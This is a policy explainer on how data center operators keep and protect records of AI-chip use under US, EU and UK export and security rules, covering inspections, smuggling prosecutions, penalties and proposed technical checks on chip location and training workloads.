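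Allocation records, quota changes, ownership checks, inventory changes and the settings that link or separate sites are worth keeping in full. After a few weeks, a company can delete temperature readings and routine messages confirming that a machine is on. If it relies on the exception for recommender systems, it may want to keep more technical detail about the relevant customer's jobs. Before summarizing any log, a company must be sure that the log is not a required US export record, which it must keep whole.

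### Making the log hard to alter

An inspector will want to know whether someone could have changed the log after the event. Several ordinary security measures make that difficult, and each has a weakness the others can partly cover.

The first step is to synchronize every machine's clock to the same source, because the records come from many machines. Suppose a chip passes from one customer to another at 14:00 and the file server's clock is four minutes slow. A file that the new customer copies at 14:02 will be stamped 13:58, and the company will attribute it to the previous customer. Recording times in UTC, the international standard, prevents similar errors between sites, since local times in Johor and Frankfurt differ by six or seven hours depending on the season.

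With write-once storage, not even an administrator can change or delete an entry before a set date. The operator often does not know that date when it makes the entry, because the US retention period may run from the end of a contract, but it can set a minimum and extend it later. The operator should keep employees' names out of this storage, or it may be unable to delete personal data when European law requires it. The locked log can use account numbers instead, with the names in a separate register that has its own retention schedule.

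A hash chain exposes changes. The software computes each entry's fingerprint from its contents and the fingerprint of the entry before it:

fingerprint of entry *n* = H(fingerprint of entry *n* − 1, contents of entry *n*)

Here H is a published hash function such as SHA-256. If someone alters entry 500, its fingerprint no longer matches, and neither does any later one. However, a person who controls the whole system could alter the entry and recompute the rest of the chain. To guard against that, the operator can send the latest fingerprint to an outside auditor every day. The auditor learns nothing about the customers from it but can later use it to confirm that the log has not changed.

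Removing an expired entry from the middle of a chain looks the same as tampering. A company can avoid this by keeping a separate chain for each retention period and deleting whole months at a time. It should correct mistakes by adding a new entry that refers to the old one, never by editing the old one. This keeps the chain intact and preserves the first version, as BIS requires of systems that store copies in place of originals.

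The people who assign chips should not administer the log, and the salesperson who wins a customer should not approve that customer's ownership check. Deleting records outside the schedule should require two people. In a small company where the same few engineers run everything, an outside service could hold the log.

None of this helps if an entry was false from the beginning. If a salesperson registers a front company as the customer, the hash chain will preserve that false entry. The operator has a better chance of catching it by comparing records from independent sources, such as the name on the bank transfer, the contract and the company registry.

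### A combined retention schedule

The table lists the retention periods under the American, European and British rules. The last column gives a suggested schedule for a company subject to all three, which exceeds the legal requirements in places.

| Record | United States | European Union | Great Britain | Suggested schedule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sale, shipping and license papers | Five years from the latest event | Five years from the end of the calendar year | Three years from the end of the calendar year | Five years from the end of the year of the latest event |
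| Transactions under OFAC sanctions rules | Ten years | Separate sanctions law | Separate sanctions law | At least ten years |
| Listed chips moved between EU countries | Five years, if the EAR cover the chips | Three years from the end of the calendar year | None | As for sale papers |
| Chip inventory and its changes | Five years, if it is an export record or a license requires it | Set by the company's security policy | No fixed period | Five years from the end of the year the chip leaves |
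| Allocation log, without names | Depends on the license and the disputed catch-all | No period in export law | No period in export law | Five years from the end of the year the contract ends |
| Identity and ownership checks | Five years, if connected with an export | Five years for end-user details in export records | Three years for the same details | As for the allocation log |
| Sign-ins by named users | Disputed, unless a license requires them | Set by the company, within GDPR limits | Set by the company, within UK GDPR limits | 12 months |
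| Access to controlled designs | Five years from the release or the end of the authorization | Five years from the end of the calendar year of the export | Three years from the end of the calendar year of the export | Five years from the end of the year access ends |
| Logs of high-risk AI systems | No equivalent | Six months, from December 2027 at the earliest | No equivalent | Six months |
| Utilization samples | No fixed period | Set by the company | No fixed period | 90 days, then hourly summaries |

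Keeping records for five years from the end of the calendar year in which an event occurs satisfies both the American and the European rule, and adds at most a year of storage. If the robotics company's contract ends on 31 March 2029, the American period would end on 31 March 2034 and the suggested one on 31 December 2034. Licenses can require longer retention, so the company should enter each license's own period in the schedule.

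The five-year US retention requirement looks unlikely to change soon. PRIA's *One-Year Halt on Tighter Export Rules for Watchlisted Firms*, a plain-language guide to federal notices, lists a 2026 Commerce Department request to renew it unchanged. The guide puts the number of affected businesses at about 100,000.

#### Holds on deletion

A request from an agency overrides the schedule, so the operator needs a way to stop deletion quickly. Suppose the operator deletes sign-in records after 12 months, and BIS asks on 1 September 2028 for everything connected with account 20418. The oldest remaining sign-in records date from 1 September 2027. If the legal department takes ten days to pass the request to the engineers, the operator will lose ten days of records that it had when BIS asked.

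The hold should list the agency, the date of the request, the accounts or serial numbers it covers and every system that stores the relevant records. Engineers often forget the backups, the billing system or the software that turns samples into hourly averages. In Europe it is usually better to copy the affected entries to a separate locked store than to suspend deletion for every customer. Someone has to take over the hold if the employee who set it up leaves.

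The company should also record each routine deletion, noting the range of entries, the date and the rule in the schedule that applied. Without this record, an inspector who finds no entries for May 2027 cannot tell whether the company followed its policy or destroyed evidence.

### Where record systems fail

Shared accounts are a common weakness. If 40 people at the robotics company sign in as "ml-team", the operator can still work out the company's TPP, because the limit depends on the company, but it cannot tell whether one of the 40 works for a military institute. A shared administrator account is worse, since any of several technicians might have moved chips to an unrecorded customer. Reused account numbers also cause trouble. If the operator closes account 20418 in 2029 and gives the number to a German manufacturer, a search may attribute the robotics company's old jobs to the manufacturer.

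Resellers often keep worse records than the data center operators that supply them, and some will close before the retention period ends. An operator's contract can require a reseller to record the same fields in the same format and deliver a copy every month. If the reseller fears losing its customers to the operator, an independent auditor could hold the customer names and give the operator only the totals for each headquarters country.

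A customer's ownership can change without the operator knowing. Suppose a Beijing group buys one of the operator's Singapore customers on 1 August 2027, and the operator learns of it on 20 September. The record should include both dates. The sale changed whether the customer counts toward the limit, but under US law the operator's responsibility may depend on what it knew, or should have suspected, in the seven weeks between. If staff replace the old owner with the new one, the file will make it look as if the operator had served a Chinese-owned company from the start. Checking owners again every six months, and whenever a customer asks for a larger quota, would keep such gaps short.

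The file should also record the size of each owner's stake. In September 2025 BIS issued a rule extending its restrictions on listed companies to businesses in which they own at least half. A notice in the Federal Register (2025) suspended the rule's amendments until 9 November 2026. Unless BIS prolonged the suspension, a customer half owned by a listed company could have been free of these restrictions in October 2026 and subject to them in December. A file that names only the ultimate parent could omit the listed company, which might own half the customer without being its ultimate parent.

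Early deletion is usually an accident. Amazon's CloudTrail, for example, shows only the last 90 days of account activity unless the customer arranges longer storage. Companies also lose records when they move to new software and switch off the old database, or when they keep the data but not the program that can read it.

Selling the chips creates a similar risk. Nanos and colleagues relay reports that data center operators with Chinese tenants have been trying to sell their Nvidia chips since the November 2026 rule. When the servers leave, staff may wipe the management system along with the disks and lose the records linking serial numbers to past customers. The sale also restarts the five-year US retention period for the original export documents.

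A company can look for such gaps by picking a serial number from an old packing list and a date at least a year ago, then asking someone who did not build the system to answer the inspector's four questions. The test should include some chips the company no longer owns.

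## How authorities check the records and punish failures

Agents of BIS's Office of Export Enforcement (OEE) and the export control officers BIS posts to embassies and consulates carry out most U.S. inspections. They normally check chip records only when a particular buyer or shipment raises doubts. What they can then demand depends on where the records are and whether anyone was required to keep them.

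### How a US check proceeds

Authorities may become suspicious because of a tip, a company's own disclosure, or a shipment whose papers do not match its contents. In the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) detained 705 shipments and seized 232, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. Detaining a shipment lets agents compare the goods with the invoice before the goods leave the country, which is much easier than checking them in a Malaysian data center a year later.

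Agents usually begin by asking for the records. Under section 762.7 of the EAR, as BIS published it in August 2026, they may ask anyone in the United States to produce the records that the EAR or a license requires that person to keep. If a company declines, OEE can issue a subpoena for documents or testimony. If the company ignores the subpoena, the Commerce Department can ask a federal district court to enforce it.

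The request power covers only records that someone has a duty to keep, but the subpoena power covers "books, records, and other writings" without repeating that limit. A provider in Virginia could argue that the limit also applies to subpoenas. On the plainer reading, it would have to hand over login records even if the disputed catch-all in Part 762 does not cover them.

A company that keeps copies instead of originals must provide equipment to read them at the place of examination and, if necessary, staff who know the system. For an allocation log, that probably means an engineer who can search the database.

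If the chips are abroad, BIS may send an officer to see them, which it calls an end-use check. A pre-license check takes place before BIS decides on an application, and a post-shipment verification after delivery. BIS completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025, of which only 54 were pre-license checks. These figures cover all exports that BIS controls, including machine tools and aircraft parts.

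On site, the officer compares the machines with the exporter's packing lists, usually by looking at a sample. Suppose the lists show 300 servers in a hall and smugglers have replaced 30 of them with empty cases. If the officer opens 20 servers at random, the chance of finding at least one fake is:

1 − (270/300 × 269/299 × … × 251/281) ≈ 89 percent

If only three servers are fake, the chance falls to 19 percent. Both figures apply only if the officer opens the cases. An officer who only reads the serial-number stickers may find nothing wrong even after checking all 300.

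A check can end with no action, a warning letter, an administrative case or a criminal prosecution. In fiscal year 2025, the U.S. Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent 455 warning letters and completed 53 administrative cases, and its investigations led to 65 criminal convictions. An administrative case opens with a charging letter, in which BIS must state the essential facts, the provisions it believes the company violated and the possible sanctions. The company can contest the charges before an administrative law judge, but most companies settle.

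### Demands on a data center abroad

Outside the United States, section 762.7 applies only to people who must keep records under the EAR or a BIS license or authorization. They must produce the records, or copies, when a BIS official asks. If the Malaysian operator from the earlier examples has no such recordkeeping duty, BIS can still ask for its allocation log, but the operator can lawfully refuse.

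BIS can subpoena a foreign company's American parent or US office, but it has little direct legal power over a company with neither. It also generally needs the host government's cooperation to enter a building abroad for an end-use check.

BIS controls the supply of chips, so if a data center refuses to show its records, BIS can reject its next application, suspend its license or withdraw its validated end-user status. It can also put the company on the Unverified List, which stops exporters from using license exceptions to supply it. When a foreign government blocks a check, under an October 2022 policy, BIS gives that government 60 days to allow it before adding the company to the Unverified List. After another 60 days, BIS can move the company to the Entity List.

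These measures can hurt an innocent company whose government refuses a check. According to a bill before Congress, reproduced by Congress.wiki, inconclusive or failed checks can lead BIS to list companies by mistake. The measures also work poorly against a company that already has all the chips it wants, but for a growing data center, losing access to new chips could be worse than a fine.

Suppliers can impose a similar sanction without waiting for the government. *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that Nvidia put Megaspeed on a do-not-ship list. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said it did so because Megaspeed refused to open some boxes.

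### Inspection in the European Union and the United Kingdom

EU law leaves export inspections to the member states. Article 28 of Regulation 2021/821 requires each state to empower its authorities to gather information on any order or transaction involving dual-use items and to check that companies apply the controls properly. These powers may include entering the premises of anyone with an interest in an export. The Regulation requires "effective, proportionate and dissuasive" penalties but does not set the amounts.

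The officials who can ask for export records are often not the ones who can ask for a data center's security logs:

| Place | Export records | Security logs of cloud and data center companies |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | Customs offices, which audit exporters, and BAFA, the licensing authority | Federal Office for Information Security |
| Netherlands | Customs, through a team that specializes in strategic goods | Authority for Digital Infrastructure |
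| Great Britain | HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC) and the Export Control Joint Unit | Information Commissioner, for cloud providers |

In Britain, the Export Control Order 2008 lets authorized officials enter business premises at a reasonable hour to inspect and copy export records. The Export Control Joint Unit, which handles license applications, also audits companies that use open licenses. HMRC investigates suspected offenses and can accept a payment instead of prosecuting. Knowingly evading the controls carries up to ten years in prison, compared with up to five in Germany for an ordinary dual-use case.

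Security regulators have the more intrusive powers over a data center's logs. Under NIS2, they can make on-site inspections and random checks of large cloud and data center companies, order security audits and demand access to data. Member states must set the maximum fine for these companies at €10 million or 2 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or above that level. But the inspectors look for weak defenses against intruders, and national law determines whether they may pass the records to the export authority.

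None of these authorities can enter a data center in Malaysia. If a Dutch company's processors end up there, Dutch customs can inspect the company's register in Eindhoven but needs Malaysian help to see the chips.

### Dummy servers in the Super Micro case

The largest AI-chip case so far shows what can happen when an inspector relies on labels. The Justice Department's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* describes an indictment that prosecutors unsealed in March 2026 against Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro, Ruei-Tsang Chang, who managed its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei Sun, a broker. Prosecutors allege that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, ostensibly for its own use, and that a logistics firm repacked them in unmarked boxes for shipment to China. At least $510 million of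 the servers allegedly went there between late April and mid-May 2025.

Prosecutors say the defendants and the buyer's executives prepared documents and messages that falsely presented the Southeast Asian company as the end user, so that Super Micro's compliance staff would approve the sales.

Those staff audited the buyer in August 2025. They counted 2,107 servers, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). Prosecutors say the machines were non-working replicas, so the audit may have recorded an accurate count of fake servers. Before a Commerce Department inspection that December, cameras allegedly filmed Sun and others using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers onto replicas. Prosecutors also allege that Sun posed as an assistant at the buyer's law firm and answered questions during the inspection.

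The evidence contradicting the stickers came from the surveillance video and the defendants' messages about quantities and Chinese delivery addresses. An inspector can look for similar independent evidence on the spot by having a server switched on and asking for electricity bills and allocation logs from earlier months.

Prosecutors filed charges about ten months after the large shipments of spring 2025 and up to two years after the first purchases. The government has not said when it first became suspicious. The company's audit came only about three months after the spring shipments, so testing whether the servers worked could have exposed the alleged scheme much earlier.

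Part of this is still only alleged. Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026, according to *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (Freifeld, 2026). EconoTimes describes a plea agreement dated 12 November that covers four counts and requires him to testify if prosecutors ask. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and Chang remains at large. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro or Nvidia.

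#### The link to Megaspeed

On 8 December 2026, prosecutors added a fourth man, Shuwei Shao, to the case and tied the scheme to Megaspeed. The Justice Department's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) alleges that the defendants diverted servers on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers, among others. Shao allegedly financed the purchases and arranged the onward shipment to China. He placed orders through his own companies to hide who the orders were for, according to AFP's *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026). None of these charges has been tested in court.

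If the allegations are true, the records that the Commerce Department asked Nvidia for in May 2025 have a weakness, because a search of a supplier's files for "Megaspeed" would miss orders that Shao's companies had placed. Payment records would be a better way to find those orders, because a buyer can change the name on an order more easily than it can hide where the money came from. Commerce opened its inquiry into Megaspeed in 2024, about two years before prosecutors publicly linked the company to smuggling.

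### Smaller cases in Florida and Texas

In November 2025, the Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* announced charges against four people over Nvidia chips that a Tampa company, Janford Realtor, had bought. According to the indictment, 400 A100 chips reached China between October 2024 and January 2025, and the group received more than $3.89 million from China. Agents stopped two more exports, one of ten supercomputers containing H100 chips and another of 50 H200 chips.

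Prosecutors allege that the group falsified paperwork and created fake contracts. But it was easy to check that Janford, an estate agency, had never completed a real-estate deal. An estate agency with no sales that orders hundreds of AI chips should fail even a basic know-your-customer (KYC) check. The charges came ten months after the last completed shipment, but the two blocked exports show that investigators had detected the group's activity earlier.

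In a Texas case, Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export. The Justice Department announced the case that December. They had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. Their shipping papers misdescribed the goods and their recipients, and more than $50 million in bank transfers came from China.

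Prosecutors in the same investigation charged others over a cruder scheme, in which workers at US warehouses allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels with those of "SANDKYAN", a brand that does not exist. A customs officer comparing the box with the invoice would have found no discrepancy.

Other governments also use such records. EconoTimes reports that prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, indicted nine people in August 2026 and allege that 74 of 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips entered China. However, a court excluded key evidence in one of the five American export cases that EconoTimes reviewed.

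### When missing records are the offense

In all these cases the main accusation is that chips went to the wrong place, but a company can also break the law by losing its records of lawful exports. Section 764.2(i) of the EAR, published by the Bureau of Industry and Security, makes it a violation to fail or refuse to comply with any recordkeeping requirement of the EAR or of a license.

BIS charged an affiliate of Teledyne, an American maker of cameras and sensors, with not complying with the recordkeeping conditions of a license. According to Mondaq's *BIS's 2026 Enforcement Agenda Takes Shape*, the license allowed the affiliate to demonstrate products in China on condition that it recorded the date of each demonstration, the license that authorized it, the customer and the customer's general location.

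BIS also accused Teledyne of undervaluing the American parts in cameras it sent from Sweden to China, which led the company to conclude that it needed no license. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Penalties Issued for Export Violations* describes what appears to be the same settlement, for $1 million. That sum covers all the charges, so the amount attributable to the missing records can't be determined from it.

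An AI data center could be in the same position. If a BIS license requires an operator to record which customers use its chips, and the operator cannot produce the log, BIS can charge it without proving that a restricted customer had access. BIS would have a much harder case against an operator whose license has no logging requirement, because it would have to rely on the catch-all.

### Penalties and voluntary disclosure

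BIS can impose a civil penalty of a fixed amount per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. The Commerce Department's January 2025 inflation adjustment raised the fixed amount from $364,992 (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *Exporter Penalized for Shipments to Restricted Chinese Entity*, 2025) to $374,474.

For AI servers, twice the sale value is usually more than the fixed amount. The chip equipment maker Applied Materials paid the statutory maximum of $252 million in February 2026, which implies sales of about $126 million. The fixed amount matters more for missing logs, which have no obvious sale price. If BIS charged an operator separately for each of twelve months without required allocation records, the maximum penalty would be about $4.5 million.

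Each willful violation is a crime punishable by up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. BIS can also issue a denial order, which bars a company from taking part in exports subject to the EAR. Such an order could put a company that depends on American chips out of business.

A company that reports its own violation can expect to pay less. BIS revised its guidance on this in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Administrative and Enforcement Provisions* (2024). The guidance sets a starting figure, which BIS then adjusts for matters such as cooperation and the quality of the company's compliance program. The table applies it to one unlicensed shipment of servers worth $10 million:

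| Seriousness | Company discloses | Company does not disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Up to half the value: $5 million | Up to the full value: $10 million |
| Egregious | Up to half the maximum: $10 million | Up to the maximum: $20 million |

The final penalty can be far lower than the maximum. GlobalFoundries, an American chip manufacturer, made 74 unlicensed shipments worth $17.1 million to a Chinese company on the Entity List after a data-entry error kept the recipient out of its screening. It paid $500,000 in November 2024, although the maximum was $34.2 million. BIS credited the company for disclosing the shipments, cooperating and the measures it took afterward.

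Good records help a company get credit for disclosing a violation. The company has to report before the government learns of the same violation from another source, and dated files help prove that it did. It also has to explain what happened. An exporter that finds one of its servers in Shenzhen can give BIS a full account only if it has records of the rest of the shipment and everyone who handled it. Otherwise, it may have to report a violation without knowing how large it is.

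Records can also prove that a violation was deliberate, which is one reason some companies hesitate to disclose violations. But BIS treats a deliberate decision not to disclose a significant violation as an aggravating factor, which can increase the penalty. Disclosure to BIS does not bind the Justice Department, so a company that suspects a crime has to consider approaching prosecutors too.

### Whether BIS can read what it may demand

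BIS already has the right to demand more records than its staff could examine. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the agency, largely conceded this in July 2026 when he told Congress that his agents have "more cases and leads than they can handle" (Kessler, 2026, *FY27 BIS Budget*). He said the enforcement unit had 299 positions, with 25 officials overseas, and asked for money to raise those numbers to 669 and 65. The unit's budget would grow from $122 million to $301 million.

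The overseas posts look particularly stretched. Export control officers carried out about 1,620 end-use checks in fiscal year 2025, or about 88 percent of the total. Split among 25 officials, that is about 65 each, more than one a week, across 73 countries and on top of their other duties. At that pace, an officer can count servers and read labels but would struggle to spend several days comparing chip identifiers with an allocation log.

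The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, found that money was only part of the problem, because BIS also had no long-term workforce plan and planned its staffing one year at a time. BIS's funding roughly doubled between fiscal years 2013 and 2024, and its funded positions agency-wide rose from 403 to 585. It spent much of the recent increase on controls against Russia and a new office for technology supply chains, neither of which was set up to examine chip logs.

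Officials reply that enforcement has become much stronger anyway. Kessler points out that total penalties rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. End-use checks also rose, from a little over 1,400 in fiscal year 2024. The increase in checks is evidence of more work, but the penalty figures are weaker evidence of greater capacity, because Cadence alone accounted for $95 million of the roughly $108 million in administrative penalties in fiscal year 2025. The other 52 cases averaged about $250,000.

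Finding out who owns a customer, or whether a server exists, may be harder than reading the logs. Ordinary software can add up a year of a data center's allocation records in minutes, but checking owners and servers takes investigators who can follow payments and visit warehouses. Kessler's request includes 38 positions in the licensing unit for engineers and other technical experts, who could help agents interpret the records a data center hands over. The 40 extra officials abroad would be more useful for detecting fake servers like those in the Super Micro case, provided they have time to switch the machines on.

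## Using logs for real-time oversight

As of 8 December 2026, no US, EU or UK export or cybersecurity rule appears to give an authority real-time data on where AI chips are or who is using them. The closest equivalent is the inventory that approved data centers send BIS every six months. If someone steals a server at a random time between two inventories, the next inventory, which should reveal the loss, will arrive three months later on average.

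Companies monitor their own chips continuously, and some must tell an authority quickly when something goes wrong. Neither arrangement is government monitoring, though both are easily mistaken for it.

| Arrangement | Who sees the data | How soon | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live government feed | A public authority | Seconds or minutes | No known requirement |
| Incident report under NIS2 | The national cybersecurity authority or response team | First warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident | Required in the EU |
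| Operator's own security monitoring | The operator | Often minutes | Required of EU cloud and data center providers |
| Inventory from an approved data center | BIS | Every six months | Condition of approval |

Incident reports concern damage to a provider's services or data. An intruder hijacking 500 chips might trigger one, but a Chinese customer's order for 500 more chips would not, even if it put the operator over the US computing limit.

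### Early plans to log training runs

In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed that AI chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. An inspector could compare the snapshots with the developer's account of its work and find any training run the developer had left out. No government adopted the scheme.

Instead, the Biden administration's Executive Order 14110 required developers to tell the federal government about their security practices and any training runs of more than 10^26 operations (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026, *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*). The 8,000 chips in the earlier example would need about a year to reach that total. The order lasted from October 2023 until January 2025, when President Trump rescinded it.

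In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a related rule that would have required American companies that rent out computing power to identify each foreign customer by name, address, means of payment, email address and telephone number, and to find out who owned the customer. The companies would also have had to record the network addresses and access times they used to verify who controlled an account. They would have kept these records for two years after the customer closed or last used the account, compared with five years for export records.

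The proposal would also have required a provider to report within 15 days if it knew that a foreign customer was training a large model that might help with cyberattacks. That is faster than a six-monthly inventory, but the Commerce Department would still have relied on companies' reports about their customers, with no direct view of the chips.

The department does not appear to have issued a final rule, so the proposal binds nobody. Its reports on training came from the Biden order that Trump rescinded, but its identity checks came from an order Trump had signed in January 2021, so a future rule on identity checks would not need to revive the Biden order. In the meantime, BIS has used chip controls to reach the same customers, with its November 2026 rule on data centers that serve Chinese companies.

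### Measuring how far away a chip can be

Most current proposals for live oversight concern location, which is easier to check than use. The usual method works like this:

1. A "landmark" server at a known address sends the chip a fresh random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key that its manufacturer built into it, and returns the result.
3. The server checks the signature, which identifies the chip, and notes how long the reply took.
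4. The server converts that time into the greatest distance the chip could be from it.
5. Other landmark servers do the same, and the chip must be somewhere inside all their circles.

The number has to be new each time, or a smuggler could play back an old reply. The conversion in the fourth step relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light:

maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

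If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most about 1,500 km away (299,792 km per second × 0.010 seconds ÷ 2). Light in optical fiber travels at roughly two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, so the limit is about 1,000 km if the signal travels only by fiber. A cautious inspector would use the larger figure, because part of the route might be a faster radio link. The time the chip spends computing its signature makes it seem farther away than it is, but the limit still holds.

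If a landmark server in Kuala Lumpur gets a reply from a chip in 10 milliseconds, the chip cannot be in Shenzhen, about 2,500 km away, because the round trip would take nearly 17 milliseconds even at the speed of light.

A slow reply proves much less about a chip's location than a fast one. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) calls round-trip time "one-sided evidence", because whoever controls the machine can add delay but cannot remove the time the signal needs to travel. A reply that takes 40 milliseconds could come from a chip in Shenzhen or from one in Johor on a congested line.

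The same paper tests a variant for rented chips, which recognizes a chip by a measured fingerprint instead of a manufacturer's key. The method located one chip to within 79 km where there were many landmarks nearby, but another only to within 298 km because its nearest reliable landmark was farther away. For a chip in Hanoi, which is less than 200 km from the Chinese border, a 298 km radius would include part of China, while a 79 km radius would not.

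The check also depends on the secret key staying inside the chip. If a smuggler could copy it out, an ordinary computer in Malaysia could answer for a chip in Shenzhen. Old firmware (the built-in software that controls a chip) is another possible weakness because it may contain flaws that the manufacturer has since fixed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that the H100 seems to have protection against reinstalling old versions, but judges that this protection is probably not secure enough. The paper still rates location checks of this kind as highly feasible within two to four years, though relatively imprecise.

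According to Avellar and Grunewald, researchers have built a rudimentary version of the method for the H100. Wider use would require a firmware or software update and a network of trusted servers near the main data center hubs. Neither requires new chips, so the method could in principle cover many chips that customers already own.

Location checks cannot detect remote access. A chip that stays in its rack in Kuala Lumpur will pass every check even if a developer in Shanghai is using it. An allocation log and an ownership file would still be the main evidence of who used the chip.

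### Nvidia's monitoring software

Nvidia has built software that could carry out part of such a check. Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* (December 2025) reported that customers could choose to install the software, which would estimate a chip's approximate location from the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers. An Nvidia official compared the precision to that of other internet services.

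In its announcement, Nvidia presented the software mainly as a way to keep data centers running well. A small program on each server sends readings such as temperature, power use and errors to a dashboard. The program cannot change how the chips work, and Nvidia stressed that its chips contain no tracking hardware, kill switches or backdoors.

The product, Fleet Intelligence, is now generally available and free to owners, operators and cloud tenants. Nvidia says it monitors chips in near real time and checks their integrity daily or on demand. For the integrity check, a chip signs measurements of its configuration and a remote service compares them with the expected values. The launch announcement does not list timing-based location as a feature, although customers can group machines by site.

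The signed integrity checks work on Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips but not on the Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200. Several of the smuggling cases described earlier involved these chips, and the H200 is the one BIS may license for China. An operator with H100s can use the service to monitor their temperature and workload, but would need another way to prove to an inspector that the chips are genuine.

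The software is optional and a smuggler can decline to install it, so it is most useful to honest owners. For example, if an operator's eight chips in Malaysia stop reporting at 3 a.m., the operator can send someone to check the rack instead of waiting months for the next stock count.

The readings go to a service run by Nvidia, an American company, rather than to BIS. But BIS can subpoena records in the United States, so a foreign operator that installs the program may create evidence about its data center that BIS could obtain much more easily from Nvidia than from the operator.

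### The Chip Security Act

The US House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) would make some form of verification compulsory. The May 2025 version would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on every covered chip, but sponsors have since loosened the deadline and the requirement.

The bill is now most likely to become law as part of the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the last committee chairman whose approval was needed agreed on 3 December 2026 to add three chip measures to the defense bill. The text published on 8 December includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips, according to *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026).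 The House could vote within days. The defense bill would also require the Commerce Department to make remote access to AI chips subject to a license, whereas the Remote Access Security Act would only allow it to do so.

The US House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), offered in June, sets out how the tracking requirement would work, though the December wording may differ. The requirement would apply to data center chips that are exported, reexported or transferred within a foreign country. Chips already abroad would therefore not be covered until they next changed hands or use, and chips inside the United States would be exempt.

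The June text gives the Commerce Department a choice of "chip security mechanisms":

- periodic audits or inventories at the approved site;
- periodic confirmation by an American company, or another one the department considers reliable, that it can account for all the chips;
- timed replies to a landmark server;
- any other method that shows with significant confidence that nobody has illegally diverted the chip.

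Only the timed replies could come close to real-time oversight. The department could meet the text's requirements with inventories much like those that approved data centers already send, and it may set different requirements for different regions and companies.

The text also lets the department keep a record of the location and current end user of every covered chip abroad, and require companies in the supply chain to provide the information. The record would combine information now scattered among many companies, but it would be only as current as their latest reports. The department could also require companies to notify BIS whenever a check fails to confirm that a chip is where it should be, once they have had reasonable time to investigate or make repairs.

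If the June text became law on 31 December 2026, the main deadlines would be:

| Step | Latest date |
|---|---|
| Commerce reports to Congress on suitable mechanisms | 29 July 2027 |
| Proposed regulations | 27 September 2027 |
| Final rule requiring mechanisms on exported chips | 31 December 2027 |
| First assessment of stronger mechanisms | 31 December 2028 |
| Deadline to require them after that assessment | About the end of 2030 |

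*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post on the version that a House committee passed in March, objects to these long deadlines and to the word "periodic". A data center that knows when auditors are coming can arrange what they will find. Rehman disclaims any legal expertise, but the alleged use of dummy servers in the Super Micro case supports this point. The department could address the problem in the regulations by choosing inspection dates at random, since "periodic" does not require it to announce them.

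In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately said the company could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). Nobody put this in writing and Nvidia did not comment, so the claim rests on Foster's word. Nvidia's own software is better evidence that the basic method works, although it does not prove that the method would withstand a determined smuggler.

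### Telling training from other work

Checking what chips are doing is harder. Most research tries to distinguish training, which repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside a model, from inference, which uses a finished model to answer questions or produce images. A training step has three parts: the model processes some data, the software works out how each number contributed to the errors, and an "optimizer" updates the numbers. Inference involves only the first. The other two parts leave traces in a chip's power use that an observer can detect without seeing the data or the model.

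#### Readings from the chip itself

Rahman and Tajdari built a classifier to recognize AI training from nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including power, temperature, memory use and data traffic. They took the readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine kinds of chip, from a laptop processor to the B200, with at most eight chips working together. The runs included training, inference and unrelated work such as video rendering and cryptocurrency mining.

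The classifier was right on 98.2 percent of the runs it had not been trained on. It missed 1.1 percent of training runs and wrongly flagged 3.1 percent of the others. These error rates would be a problem in a data center where training is rare. If ten of 1,000 daily jobs were training, the classifier would probably catch all ten but also flag about 30 others, so three out of four alarms would be false. An operator could reduce false alarms by raising the threshold, but the classifier would then miss more training runs.

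Rahman and Tajdari also tried to fool their own classifier. Over five rounds they devised 20 families of disguise, such as slowing the chip down or mixing training with inference, and improved the classifier after each round. Accuracy averaged 92.2 percent on families left out of the classifier's training, but ranged from 43 to 87 percent on the hardest disguises. When training was spread across several chips, the classifier detected at least 99.6 percent of those workloads. This is encouraging for oversight because large models need many chips, although the test's eight chips are far fewer than the thousands in a large training run.

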